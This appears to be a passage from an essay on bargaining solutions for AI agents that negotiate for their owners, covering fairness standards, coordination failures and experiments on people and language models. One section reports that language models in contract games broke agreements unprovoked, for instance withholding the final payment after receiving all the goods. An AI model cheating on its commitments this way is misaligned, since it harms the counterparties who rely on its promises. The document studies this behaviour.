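|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash from (40, 5) | Nash from (0, 0) | 65 | 50 | 115 |
| Nash from (0, 0) | Nash from (40, 5) | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky from (0, 0) | Nash from (0, 0) | 55.6 | 50 | 105.6 |
| Nash from (0, 0) | Kalai-Smorodinsky from (0, 0) | 50 | 44.4 | 94.4 |

The agents overbook the machine when each follows the calculation that suits its own owner. If the machine then rejects both bookings, the owners go back to utilities of 40 and 5, so a difference of 5.6 hours can lose them everything they would have gained by cooperating. When each agent instead follows the calculation that suits the other owner, some hours go unused, which is a modest loss.

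Agents can also agree on the payoffs but fail to coordinate their actions. Both van agents may work out that the firms should take turns driving and get 8 each. If each assumes that the other firm starts, nobody drives on Monday and both drive on Tuesday. The firms then average 3 each, half of what they'd get by running their own vans every day. Treutlein describes a similar problem and expects it to be rare, because it arises only when different combinations of actions give exactly the same payoffs. But an arrangement as ordinary as taking turns meets that condition.

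Two generous agents can also waste resources by using different exchange rates between their owners' utilities. Suppose A's agent will give up 2 units of A's utility to add 1 to B's, while B's agent will give up only 1 unit of B's to add 1 to A's. If A's agent withdrew help worth 1 to B, A would save 2. If B's agent withdrew help worth 1.5 to A, B would save 1.5. Both owners would be 0.5 better off. Treutlein proves that agents maximising different weighted sums of the owners' utilities always miss gains like these, provided their options vary smoothly and each agent's contribution to the utilities adds to the other's.

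### Agents with different ideas of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies normative disagreement, in which separately trained agents follow incompatible principles for choosing among agreements that would benefit everyone.

Their simplest example is a choice between two concerts. If both players go to hear Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both go to hear Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they go to different concerts, they get nothing. Bach gives the higher total, while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the highest Nash product. Every impartial rule would allow the coin toss if the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3), so the difficulty comes from the asymmetry.

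Stastny and colleagues trained small reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, in four games. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a grid game about collecting coins each have one obvious way to cooperate, while the repeated concert game and a modified coin game have several. In the modified coin game, the players earn the most in total if they always step onto a shared coin together, but one of them gains more. A more equal arrangement lets the other player sometimes take a private coin.

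The agents were trained in one of two ways. In the first, each agent takes account of how its behaviour affects what the other learns, without being given a fairness rule. The second produces a kind of tit-for-tat. The agent learns to cooperate in whatever way maximises a chosen measure of welfare, and it punishes a partner that doesn't cooperate in that way. The measure was either the sum of the rewards or that sum minus a penalty for inequality.

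In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original coin game, agents that had never met generally cooperated. In the other two games, their scores fell slightly when they shared a fairness rule and sharply when they didn't. In the concert game, agents without an explicit rule settled on different concerts in separate training runs, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate. So agents can learn a fairness standard that their designer didn't choose, and it can conflict with the standard other agents have learned.

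Tit-for-tat agents' scores in the modified coin game depend heavily on the pairing. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and a score of 1 means the players did as well as possible by at least one of the rules.

| One player's rule | Other player maximises the sum | Other player penalises inequality | Other player accepts either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
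| Penalises inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either rule | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Mixing the two rules gives 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player uses which rule. The likely explanation is the same as for the machine, where swapping the players' baselines changes the total claims from 115 to 85. Players clash if each follows the rule that favours itself, but not if each follows the rule that favours its partner. Generosity works here because the players can divide the gains. It wouldn't help in the concert game, where two players who each went to the other's favourite concert would miss each other.

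Some agents in the coin game also mistook a partner's fair play for cheating and punished it. Baumann therefore recommends proportionate punishment, so that a disagreement about fairness reduces cooperation without ending it permanently.

These were small networks in simple games, and each agent knew the other's rewards exactly. Later work has mostly confirmed that the problem exists without measuring how common it is. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark for language models based on the board game Diplomacy, includes a small example in which two players border the same neutral province. Each player wants the province, and giving it to either one is efficient and stable.

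*Fairness over Equality* (2026) points out that agents trained to dislike inequality may punish a fully cooperative partner just because its role earns more. It proposes comparing each agent's rewards with the range it could have earned. This seems sensible, but it is another fairness standard, one that resembles Kalai-Smorodinsky, and it can conflict with the others unless both agents adopt it.

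*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests language models on safety scenarios built from six simple games. In 90 per cent of the scenarios, three welfare rules pick the same best outcomes. Different models playing together still scored 6 points lower on average than copies of the same model. This suggests that agents can fail to coordinate even when the rules agree, but the benchmark has too few scenarios where the rules conflict to show how agents would handle those conflicts.

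### When it pays to insist

Owners may also choose a standard because it favours them. Suppose each can instruct its agent to use the fallbacks either as a baseline, which gives A 65 hours and B 35, or only as floors, which gives them 50 each. If the claims don't fit, the owners get their fallbacks. The utilities of A and B are then:

| | B's agent uses floors | B's agent uses baselines |
|---|---|---|
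| A's agent uses floors | (50, 25) | (50, 17.5) |
| A's agent uses baselines | (40, 5) | (65, 17.5) |

If one owner is certain to use a rule, the other cannot gain by departing from it. But A prefers one matching pair and B prefers the other, so the owners are playing the concert game again.

A should insist on baselines if it thinks B's agent is more than 40 per cent likely to use them too, while B should insist on floors only if it thinks A's agent is more than 62.5 per cent likely to do the same. A can take the larger risk because its fallback is better. The owners' unequal power can therefore still affect the agreement through the choice of standard, even if both standards were written to be fair. If both owners are optimistic that the other will give way, each insists on its own standard and they clash.

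Some evidence suggests that greedy agents do worse than cooperative ones when their partners have firm views of their own. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a game against choices that students had made earlier. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk in a set to one of the two players. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value. Otherwise, both lose a fifth of its value. The larger model, GPT-oss-120B, averaged 29.1 points with a cooperative prompt and 27.3 with a greedy one, while the smaller version averaged 29.9 and 25.3. However, the students' choices were fixed, so a greedy model couldn't pressure anyone into giving way.

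### A published common standard

If both designers adopt the same published specification, neither owner can gain by secretly using another rule, so nobody has to enforce the choice of rule. For example, when B's agent is certain to use floors, A gets 50 by also using floors and 40 by insisting on baselines. A could still gain by misreporting the figures that the specification uses.

Companies can gain from a self-serving choice earlier, while people are writing the standard. A company that nearly always has the better fallback would lobby for the standard to use baselines, and if it failed, it might publish a rival standard and persuade its partners to adopt it. If both standards became popular, two agents could again arrive at different agreements. This is a reason to let a platform or an industry body choose the standard, preferably before the owners know which side of a typical deal they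 will be on.

Besides the solution and the baseline, the standard has to specify the units of utility, the list of possible agreements, the source and date of the figures, and a rule for breaking ties, such as which firm drives on Mondays. It should also specify how to round, because an agent that rejects any overbooking will reject 100.1 hours.

### The Nash solution as a focal point

Agents without a common specification might still converge on an answer that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Aharon and colleagues explain that when two people can win a prize by naming the same number from 1 to 100, they often choose 1, 50 or 100, although any number would win if both chose it.

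Treutlein argues that the Nash solution could be a focal point for agents that can't communicate. The solution is a simple formula that follows from plausible axioms, so an agent looking for a principled rule may expect a similar agent to find the same one. A version of Rubinstein's haggling model also supports the Nash solution, because the outcome approaches it as the risk of breakdown after each rejected offer shrinks. Treutlein also found more than ten times as many papers on Google Scholar for the Nash solution as for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

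He admits that some of this prominence may be an accident of who published first, and that his claim about similar agents is a psychological judgement, not a proof. How the prominence arose might not matter much for language models, because a model trained on ten times as much text about one solution may well default to it.

A stronger argument comes from Nash's 1953 paper. Suppose each party names a claim, and both get what they claimed if the claims total no more than 100 hours. Any split of the full 100 hours is then an equilibrium. If B claims 30, for instance, A can do no better than claim 70.

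But suppose the agents are slightly unsure how many hours the machine has. An extra hour raises the risk of a clash by the same amount whoever claims it. If a clash leaves both owners with nothing, an extra hour increases A's gain by a fraction 1/a and B's by 1/b, where a and b are their claims. Both agents will be content with their claims only if these fractions are equal, so a = b, and each claims close to 50 hours. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) restates the general result that the Nash solution is the only equilibrium of the game that survives all small disturbances of this kind.

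This reasoning is awkward for anyone who favours floors, because if a clash leaves the owners with their real fallbacks, it requires a − 40 = b − 10, which gives A 65 hours. Calling 50 each the fair split depends on treating a breakdown as impossible, but two agents that can't communicate risk one. A published standard removes most of that risk, and with it this argument for using the fallbacks as the baseline.

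Treutlein leaves the disagreement point open, so his argument doesn't settle the matter either. An owner would gain nothing by using Kalai-Smorodinsky against a partner known to use Nash, but could still choose the disagreement point that suits it and truthfully say that its agent follows the Nash solution.

Language models have some ability to find focal points. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that groups of about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered. The models often matched each other's answers at least as well as the people did, though the people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Models from the same family agreed more often than models from different families.

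Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose arbitrarily, for example by picking the first option in a shuffled list. Two agents that did this would choose different agreements if they listed the candidates in different orders. None of the questions asked models to choose a bargaining solution, so this is only indirect evidence about whether they would converge on the Nash bargaining solution.

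### Accepting any of several fair rules

Stastny and colleagues also gave their tit-for-tat agents a set of rules instead of one. If the partner seems to be following a different fair rule, the agent picks again from its set. It punishes only what it still classes as cheating. In the concert game, pairs failed only when their sets had no rule in common. In the modified coin game, the worst pairing's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player could switch rules.

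This approach only works if the agents interact repeatedly, because an agent has to see what its partner does. If two flexible agents each choose at random between the same two rules, they have a 50% chance of matching in each round and need two rounds on average. That delay matters little for daily deliveries, but it makes the approach useless for a single booking.

It also rewards owners who refuse to be flexible. If B's agent accepts either baselines or floors and A's agent accepts only baselines, A always gets its 65 hours. Stastny and colleagues show that in such games, any agent that reaches efficient agreements with partners following different rules can be exploited by some of them. Language models may already be too flexible. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that they bargained conservatively and accepted most offers in a trading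 game.

B can limit the damage by giving way only some of the time. A's average payoff from insisting is 40 + 25q, where q is the probability that B's agent gives way. If q is below 0.4, A does better by using floors, provided it knows B's policy. If A insists anyway, B must accept a clash more than 60 per cent of the time.

### Explicit communication

Even one message can prevent an accidental mismatch. If each agent states its rule, its baseline and the hours it means to book, the two can correct any difference before it causes a failure.

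When the owners want different standards, agents that can talk end up bargaining over which standard to use. Suppose A's agent announces that it can follow only baselines. If B's agent believes this, it should accept a utility of 17.5, because a clash would give it 5. An owner can therefore gain by choosing a self-serving standard, making its agent inflexible, and announcing this first.

The announcement may also be a bluff. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI negotiators could make commitments to each other based on shared values, without revealing their utilities or source code. It lists as an open question how to stop agents from falsely claiming to be principled. Until someone answers it, B's agent should want evidence, such as a specification that A published before this deal came up.

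The agents could instead reveal their standards at the same time and toss a coin to choose between them. A would average 57.5 hours and B 42.5, with nothing wasted. But owners would have a reason to choose extreme standards. If A's agent named a standard that gave A 80 hours, A's average would rise to 65. The coin toss works only if both agents must choose from a short list of standards that other people have already judged fair.

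### A fallback rule for clashes

The remaining approach is to accept that agents will sometimes clash and to reduce the harm when they do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers owners who submit programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting between their owners. One slot gives the owners payoffs of 3 and 1, another gives them 1 and 3, and a third gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both owners get nothing.

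Each owner may submit a program that always insists on its favourite slot, expecting the other's program to give way. If both do this, they never meet. Letting the programs read each other's code doesn't help by itself, because each owner commits to a program before seeing the other's.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result would be wasteful and both programs accept the same improvement, they choose that instead. Here they could take the third slot whenever they would otherwise miss each other. As long as no other program punishes the willingness to renegotiate, an owner loses nothing by allowing it, because the step applies only when the original plans fail.

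The programs still have to agree on the improvement. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' approach, each program names a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program, and the two then pick an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under further assumptions about what the owners believe, each owner does at least as well by accepting enough outcomes to guarantee each owner their own lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is 1 each in the scheduling example.

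The guarantee is much weaker for the machine, because the owners can divide the hours in so many ways. Among the efficient divisions, the worst for A gives it only 20 hours, and the worst for B gives it none. Each owner would do better with its fallback than with its worst division.

It becomes useful if the designers recognise only two rules, baselines and floors. The smaller of A's shares under the two rules is 50 hours, and the smaller of B's is 35. If the agents take these shares after a clash, A's owner gets 50 instead of 40, B's owner gets 17.5 instead of 5, and 15 hours go unused.

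However, neither side risks anything by insisting under this rule. If B's agent uses floors, A gets 50 whether or not it insists on baselines, and if B's agent uses baselines, A gets 65 by insisting. B has the same reason to insist on floors. A rule meant for occasional clashes could therefore make them routine and leave 15 hours idle each time.

The agents could divide the idle hours equally, which gives the same 57.5 and 42.5 that the coin toss gives on average, without the gamble. Both owners would still insist on their favourite rule, but that would do no harm as long as they couldn't add new rules to the list. The owners would then in effect have a common standard, which they might as well publish.

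A simple fallback is enough in the van example. Before the first delivery, the two agents compare their versions of the standard, the figures they put into it and the driving rota. If anything differs, each firm runs its own van and gets 6, which is less than the 8 it could have had but more than the 3 it would average if each waited for the other to start. The agents then tell their owners exactly what differed.

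## Testing a specification against human judgements and in language models

Two agents that follow the same specification will agree with each other, but their owners may still find the terms unfair. A language model may also reach sensible-looking terms without following the specification. Experiments can help test whether people find the terms fair and whether the model follows the specification.

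### What Hank owes his neighbour

The stories about Hank, whom a stranger pays to interfere with a neighbour's property, were first used in an experiment on people. In 2024, Levine and colleagues recruited 360 participants online and showed each of them one offer. Most saw a sum between $100 and $1 million, and a sixth saw a threat to the life of Hank's son. Participants then judged ten kinds of damage, from painting the neighbour's mailbox blue to demolishing his house. Another 100 people estimated how much the stranger would have to pay Hank to do the same things to Hank's own property.

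People found a request more acceptable when the offer was higher, and less acceptable when the damage would cost more to compensate. Virtual bargaining predicts both effects, because a larger offer leaves Hank more money to satisfy the neighbour. But 59.7 per cent of participants rejected every request they saw, and except when Hank's son was threatened, acceptance rarely rose above half. Some of these participants may think that nobody should touch another person's property for money, while others may have imagined the negotiation and expected the neighbour to be furious.

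The participants also said how much Hank should pay the neighbour if he went ahead. Many chose half the money. Others chose roughly the cost of the damage, or the whole offer when it was too small to cover the cost.

Suppose the stranger offers Hank $10,000 and the neighbour would want $500 for the damage. If Hank pays the neighbour s, Hank gains 10,000 − s and the neighbour gains s − 500. These gains are equal when s is $5,250, which is also the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if utility is measured in money. Someone who answers $5,000 could be sharing the gains approximately or halving the cash. Levine and colleagues counted any payment from 50 to 55 per cent of the offer as an even split, so their analysis doesn't separate the two. A case where the damage is larger relative to the offer would separate them. If the offer is $1,000 and the damage is worth $400, halving the cash gives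 the neighbour $500, but equal gains require $700.

Someone who says Hank owes only $500 gives the neighbour no gain, as if Hank had all the bargaining weight. So most participants who named a payment seem to have agreed that the neighbour shouldn't lose, but disagreed about whether he should share the profit. A designer could reasonably treat the status quo as a floor because of these answers, but they give much less support to any particular division above it.

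A second experiment tested whether people were just trying to do the most good. This time the stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint the house of Steve, whose name Hank picks at random from the phone book. Hank has also read about Carol, whose house was repainted by accident. Of 163 participants, 42.3 per cent said Hank should accept and give some of the money to Steve alone, and nobody chose Carol alone. Only 1.8 per cent wanted him to give the money to charity, although that would probably do more good. Another 41.7 per cent said he should refuse. People seem to have thought that Steve had a claim because Hank needed his consent.

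People's judgements also depended on the imagined neighbour's character. Across two further rounds with 727 participants in total, people were more likely to say that Hank should accept and share the money if the neighbour was reasonable than if he was unreasonable and very protective of his house. An agent that copied this would have to model each absent owner individually. This would respect owners with unusual preferences, but it would also let a stubborn owner block agreements that a more flexible one would have to accept.

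These were hypothetical stories. *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments* adds decisions with real incentives, in five preregistered online experiments with 3,636 participants. Its main task is a new game that separates concern for agreement from concern for consequences and rules. Agreement, consent and mutual interest heavily influenced what people did in the game and influenced their moral judgements in three other settings. This makes it more plausible that people care about hypothetical agreements, though that is compatible with any of the bargaining solutions.

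### The sum or the product

The most direct evidence about solutions comes from a choice between public health proposals. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people in the United States which of three proposals was the "best compromise" between three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the proposals would reduce the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
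|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The utilitarian sum favours proposal 2 and the Nash product favours proposal 3. Some participants saw only numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, a set of boxes whose volume represented the product, or both. There were 102 participants in each condition, and these are their answers to scenarios where the two rules disagreed:

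| Visual aid | Chose the Nash option | Chose the utilitarian option |
|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

People strongly preferred the Nash option even with the area chart, which should have biased them towards the sum if it biased them at all. The results without a chart are less reliable. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42 per cent of the people without a chart chose it, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing, so many of them probably found the numbers hard to compare.

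However, proposal 3 also has the best result for the worst-off group, and it would win under the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions as well. Moore and colleagues therefore compared the Nash product with two other rules. The first maximises the smallest benefit, which is the egalitarian solution when everyone starts from the same baseline. The second uses the sum with a penalty for inequality, which they tested at many different strengths. Where these rules disagreed with the Nash product, people preferred the Nash option. Moore and colleagues didn't test Kalai-Smorodinsky, so their experiment gives a designer no reason to prefer Nash to it.

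The word "compromise" may have favoured the Nash product, because it suggests that every group should get something. Moore and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which people preferred the highest total to the best result for the worst-off. A question about which proposal the health department should fund might have produced more utilitarian answers.

All the groups also had the same disagreement point. Suppose groups 2 and 3 could each save $50 per visit even if no proposal passed, while group 1 would save nothing. If gains are measured from these fallbacks, proposal 3 gives gains of 51, 1 and 1, with a product of 51, while proposal 2 gives gains of 1, 51 and 51, with a product of 2,601. The Nash solution therefore switches to proposal 2. If the fallbacks only set the minimum each group must receive, proposal 3 still meets them and remains the solution. Adding one sentence about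 these fallbacks to the scenario would show whether people think unequal fallbacks should affect the terms of the agreement.

Neither the published choices between health proposals nor the stories about Hank test this. Experiments in which people bargain for themselves, such as Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's, show how fallbacks affect what people get, not what an impartial person would consider fair.

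### What human intuition can justify

These results matter to a designer for practical reasons. Owners are more likely to keep using an agent whose agreements seem fair to them, and an agent that can't contact the other party has to guess what that person would accept. If nearly everyone rejects the utilitarian division, which gives A 100 hours on the machine and B none, the designer should at least have a very good argument for using it.

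But an average may not show that people disagree about whether to act at all. Nearly 60 per cent of participants refused all of the stranger's offers, so an agent that followed the other 40 per cent would interfere with people's property when most people think it shouldn't. In such cases, the agent should probably wait for the absent party or ask its own owner. Levine and colleagues' analysis of the 2024 experiment suggests a cautious rule for when it can't wait. To predict whether people would find a request acceptable, they assumed that Hank had to offer enough to satisfy nine neighbours out of ten. Their results didn't depend on that exact figure, but an agent could use a similar margin when it doesn't know how much an absent owner would mind.

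The participants also had nothing at stake. Someone who thinks 50 hours each is fair in a story might feel differently after paying for a second computer. Testing real owners would be useful, ideally before they know whether they will be in A's position or B's.

A rule can be popular without being just. If people did give more to the party with the better fallback, Rawls could reply that they had become used to unequal power, which Binmore would expect to happen over time. If people ignored fallbacks, A could still leave whenever a shared agreement gave it less than 40. A designer can use the experiments to learn which terms will surprise people, but still has to argue about whether people are right to be surprised.

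### The formula and prompt in the 2025 proposal

Levine, Franklin and colleagues' proposal for AI is the most developed attempt to turn virtual bargaining into instructions for language models, so it is worth checking its details. The agent has several methods of making a decision, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation. For each method m, Levine and colleagues take the arrangement it would produce, multiply the gains of everyone affected, and subtract the cost of using the method. The agent should choose the m with the highest expected value of

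(Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ) − C(m),

where each Δu is one party's gain over a non-cooperative baseline and C(m) includes computation and the cost of getting information from people.

The paper elsewhere measures benefit against the best outside option, so the baseline is ambiguous. When the butcher offers the florist a deal worth 9, the vans' agreement could be (8, 8), (7, 9) or (6.5, 9.5), depending on whether the agents ignore the offer, treat it as a floor or use it as the florist's baseline. A programmer could defend any of these three approaches as an implementation of the proposal.

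Subtracting the cost from the product of the gains causes a second problem: the agent's choice of method depends on the units of utility, although the Nash solution itself does not. Suppose a simple rule divides the machine so that A and B gain 60 and 20, a product of 1,200, at no cost. Simulating the negotiation would find the Nash solution of 50 and 25, a product of 1,250, at a cost of 100. The agent follows the rule, since 1,200 is more than 1,150. If B's utility is measured in a unit a third as large, the products become 3,600 and 3,750. Subtracting 100 from the second leaves 3,650, so the agent simulates the negotiation instead, and B's share rises from 40 hours to 50. A designer can fix this by subtracting the cost from the logarithm of the product. Changing a unit then adds the same amount to every method's score, so the comparison between methods doesn't change.

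A programmer also has to require that nobody's gain is negative. Otherwise, the formula would rank gains of −3, −4 and 5, whose product is 60, above gains of 2 each, whose product is 8. The written definition of a contract excludes arrangements with negative gains because it requires everyone to be better off, but the formula alone doesn't.

Levine and colleagues prompted the models to imagine that everyone affected is present, with perfect information and unlimited time, and to treat whatever those people agree to as the moral answer. They also told the models that the decision won't set a precedent. The prompt doesn't contain the formula, so a model could follow all of these instructions and still divide the machine in any of the ways we have considered.

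### Why the 240 test cases can't identify a rule

The test used 240 stories in which an AI agent has to decide whether to break a rule. In the 120 hard stories, breaking the rule does little harm and benefits everyone. In the 120 easy ones, it does serious harm for a small benefit to one person. In one hard story, an assistant could save a project by retrieving a work email from the private archive of Chloe, a team member who can't be reached. The project's success would bring her a bonus and two years of job security.

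Levine and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini with four prompts. One asked only for a yes or no. The other three told the model to apply simple rules, to simulate a bargain, or to choose between the two based on the stakes and how unusual the case was. Applying rules worked well on the easy stories and badly on the hard ones. Simulating a bargain was nearly perfect on both but used the most tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost. Letting the model choose gave results in between, and helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model.

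This shows that the models could follow quite different instructions and that a longer simulation led to better answers by the test's standard of mutual benefit, which the bargaining prompt explicitly told the models to maximise. The researchers labelled every hard story "yes" and every easy story "no", so agreement with the labels measures how well a model recognises that pattern. They also wrote the stories with the help of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models they tested.

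The labels also conflict with the earlier experiment on people, in which most participants refused every offer the stranger made. The labels for the similar development stories mark a refusal as wrong whenever the reward is large and the damage is small. A model could therefore score perfectly while doing something most people would consider unacceptable.

More importantly for a designer, a model using any of the four solutions would pass. Suppose retrieving the email is worth 50 to the rest of the team and 20 to Chloe, after allowing for her loss of privacy, and leaving it alone is worth nothing to either. All four solutions recommend retrieving it, even if Chloe's disagreement payoff rises from 0 to 10. In a story where one party gains 1 and the other loses 100 if the rule is broken, all four recommend following the rule. A designer could use the stories to tell which solution a model uses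 only if different solutions led to different answers.

A story in which the team gained 50 and Chloe lost 1 would at least separate the utilitarian sum from the others, provided the team couldn't compensate her. To learn more, a tester has to ask for amounts. One of the hard stories involves a $1 million grant for a research group that needs data from a collaborator's restricted file, but doesn't say whether the collaborator would get any of the money. Asking the model how much the group owes him would reveal more about what it treats as a fair bargain than asking whether to open the file.

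Randomly chosen stories may fail to distinguish between the rules even when they include amounts. Moore and colleagues generated 19,657 scenarios with payoffs of 1, 51 or 101, and the sum and the product gave different answers in only 162. In a large existing collection of everyday moral dilemmas, they differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases. When the rules differed, GPT-4 chose the Nash option even more often than people did. But in the simpler scenarios where the rules agreed, it chose their shared answer more often than chance only when the prompt explained how to calculate the product. So its apparent preference for the Nash solution probably came from something other than calculating the product.

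### When language models make and keep contracts

Two studies from 2026 test language models on complete agreements, including the stage where each side must do what it promised. Unlike the earlier experiments on unequal agents and conflicting fairness standards, these studies also explicitly compare the result with what each side could get on its own.

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate catering contracts as customer and supplier, then carry them out over 11 simulated weeks. Ingredients could spoil, prices could change, and nobody enforced the contracts. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every pairing, with instructions only to maximise their own utility.

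The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but only 84.9 per cent of the contracts could be expected to leave both sides better off than walking away. Nearly all the failures came from the two most unpredictable environments. In one of these, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, although a simple program that gradually lowered its demands could find such contracts. In Liang and Xu's simpler negotiations, by contrast, flagship models never accepted a contract that lost one side money. Models may be more likely to accept a deal worse than their fallback when they have to estimate its value than when they can read it from the prompt.

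The models also didn't always keep contracts. In a separate set of games, Sajja and colleagues gave them contracts to carry out with a partner that always kept its side unless the model cheated first. The models broke the contract without provocation in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. The highest figure was for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods. Making contracts easier to fulfil didn't reduce the cheating. Telling the models not to cheat, or that they would meet the same partner again, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but usually also lowered their own earnings.

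This is strong evidence for treating promises between agents as breakable unless the designer has tested them, and it supports the advice that the florist should pay after every delivery instead of at Christmas. However, telling a model to maximise its own utility is close to telling it to withhold the last payment, so the evidence doesn't show how often an agent would cheat if its specification required it to carry out its part of the imagined agreement.

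In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) used a board game that gives one player a better fallback. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points and each leftover chip is worth 5. On 40 of the 80 boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips.

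Six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, played against copies of themselves. Without contracts, the players could promise to pay for each other's moves but could break the promise later. On the 40 unequal boards, no model ever made both players better off than they would have been alone. When the players could instead agree on particular squares to pay for, and a program enforced the agreement, Blue's average score rose by 68 per cent and Red's didn't change significantly.

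If both players take a shortest route, they get 140 points in total. Suppose Red could get 70 alone and Blue could get nothing, and that they can transfer points freely. With these fallbacks as the baseline, the Nash solution gives Red 105 and Blue 35. If the baseline is zero and the fallbacks are only the minimum each player must get, it gives them 70 each, so Blue gets the whole gain from cooperating. The contracts about squares look more like the second result. In about half of those on the unequal boards, each player promised to pay for the same number of squares.

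Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed chances to use Red's advantage and settled for balanced contracts, so these contracts don't establish that the models objected in principle to using fallbacks as a baseline. When the same models negotiated over points instead of squares, the contracts were often very unequal. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, only one player received any points from the other, and for the two Qwen models the figure was 74 per cent. Red did particularly well by making take-it-or-leave-it offers. A designer who tested only one kind of contract could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how the model treats power.

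The wording of a contract also affected how often players succeeded. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79 per cent of the time with contracts that a program enforced, 61 per cent with no contract, and 46 per cent with contracts in ordinary language. Players with ordinary-language contracts promised about as much as those with program-enforced contracts, but made fewer of the extra trades they still needed.

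### A procedure for testing the agent

A better test uses a problem the designer has already solved, such as the shared machine, and changes one thing at a time. A gets 1 unit of utility per hour, B gets 0.5 and can use up to 80 hours, and their fallbacks are 40 and 5. The tester gives the model its specification and these figures, then asks how many hours each owner should get.

The table shows how many of the 100 hours A should get under six specifications. In each column after the first, only one thing differs from the original problem.

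| Specification | Original problem | A's fallback rises to 48 | B can use only 50 hours | A could attack B's system | B's unit of utility is tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, fallbacks as floors | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Nash, fallbacks as baseline | 65 | 69 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Nash, fallbacks as baseline, threats count | 65 | 69 | 65 | 80 | 65 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, fallbacks as baseline | 65 | 69 | 67.8 | 65 | 65 |
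| Egalitarian, fallbacks as baseline | 56.7 | 62 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 70 |
| Utilitarian, fallbacks as floors | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 |

(The first specification measures gains from zero. Except in the third row, the specifications ignore the possible attack, which would leave A with 30 and B with −15.)

Three specifications give A 65 hours in the original problem, but the changes can distinguish between them. If A's share rises to 80 when the prompt mentions the possible attack, the model is counting threats, regardless of the explanation it gives. If tripling B's unit changes the division, the model is adding or equalising raw utilities. The fallback column is the most useful for detecting whether unequal power affects the terms.

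Kalai-Smorodinsky is the hardest to detect here because it differs from Nash by less than 3 hours. A tester who mainly wants to tell these two apart can set both fallbacks to zero and limit B to 50 hours, the case in which they differ most. Nash then gives A 50 hours and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives A 66.7. If the model's answer is 60, it may reflect an average of the two or the continuous Raiffa solution, which Steinerberger places between them. The Raiffa solution builds the agreement in tiny steps, dividing each step's gains in proportion to the most each party could still gain.

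The owner's identity should make no difference under any of the six specifications. The tester can run the same problem once with the model acting for A and once with it acting for B, then swap the owners' names, or describe one as a bank and the other as a charity. None of these changes should alter the share that goes with each set of figures. If the model books 65 hours when acting for A and 50 for B when acting for B, it is favouring whoever it works for, and two copies of it would overbook the machine. Levine and colleagues (2024) warn that people can distort an imagined negotiation to suit themselves, for instance by deciding that the neighbour never liked his lawn anyway. An agent acting for A could similarly underestimate B's need for the machine, so the tester should compare its estimates of that need when it acts for each side.

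Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the tester needs repeated runs. Suppose the answers to one version of the problem have a standard deviation of 5 hours. With 25 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 1.4 hours. That is small enough to detect the 4-hour change when A's fallback rises, but detecting the 2.8-hour change for Kalai-Smorodinsky would take about 50 runs of each version. The tester should also shuffle the order of any listed options and include a few problems where every specification gives the same answer, to check that the model understands the task.

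Next, the tester should repeat the problems with different stories, as Sajja and colleagues did when they turned their catering contracts into contracts for hotel cleaning and AI hosting. The tester can then remove the utility figures and describe the owners' needs in words. If the model was right with the figures but wrong without them, it can apply the rule but estimates utilities badly. If it was wrong both times, better information about the owners won't help.

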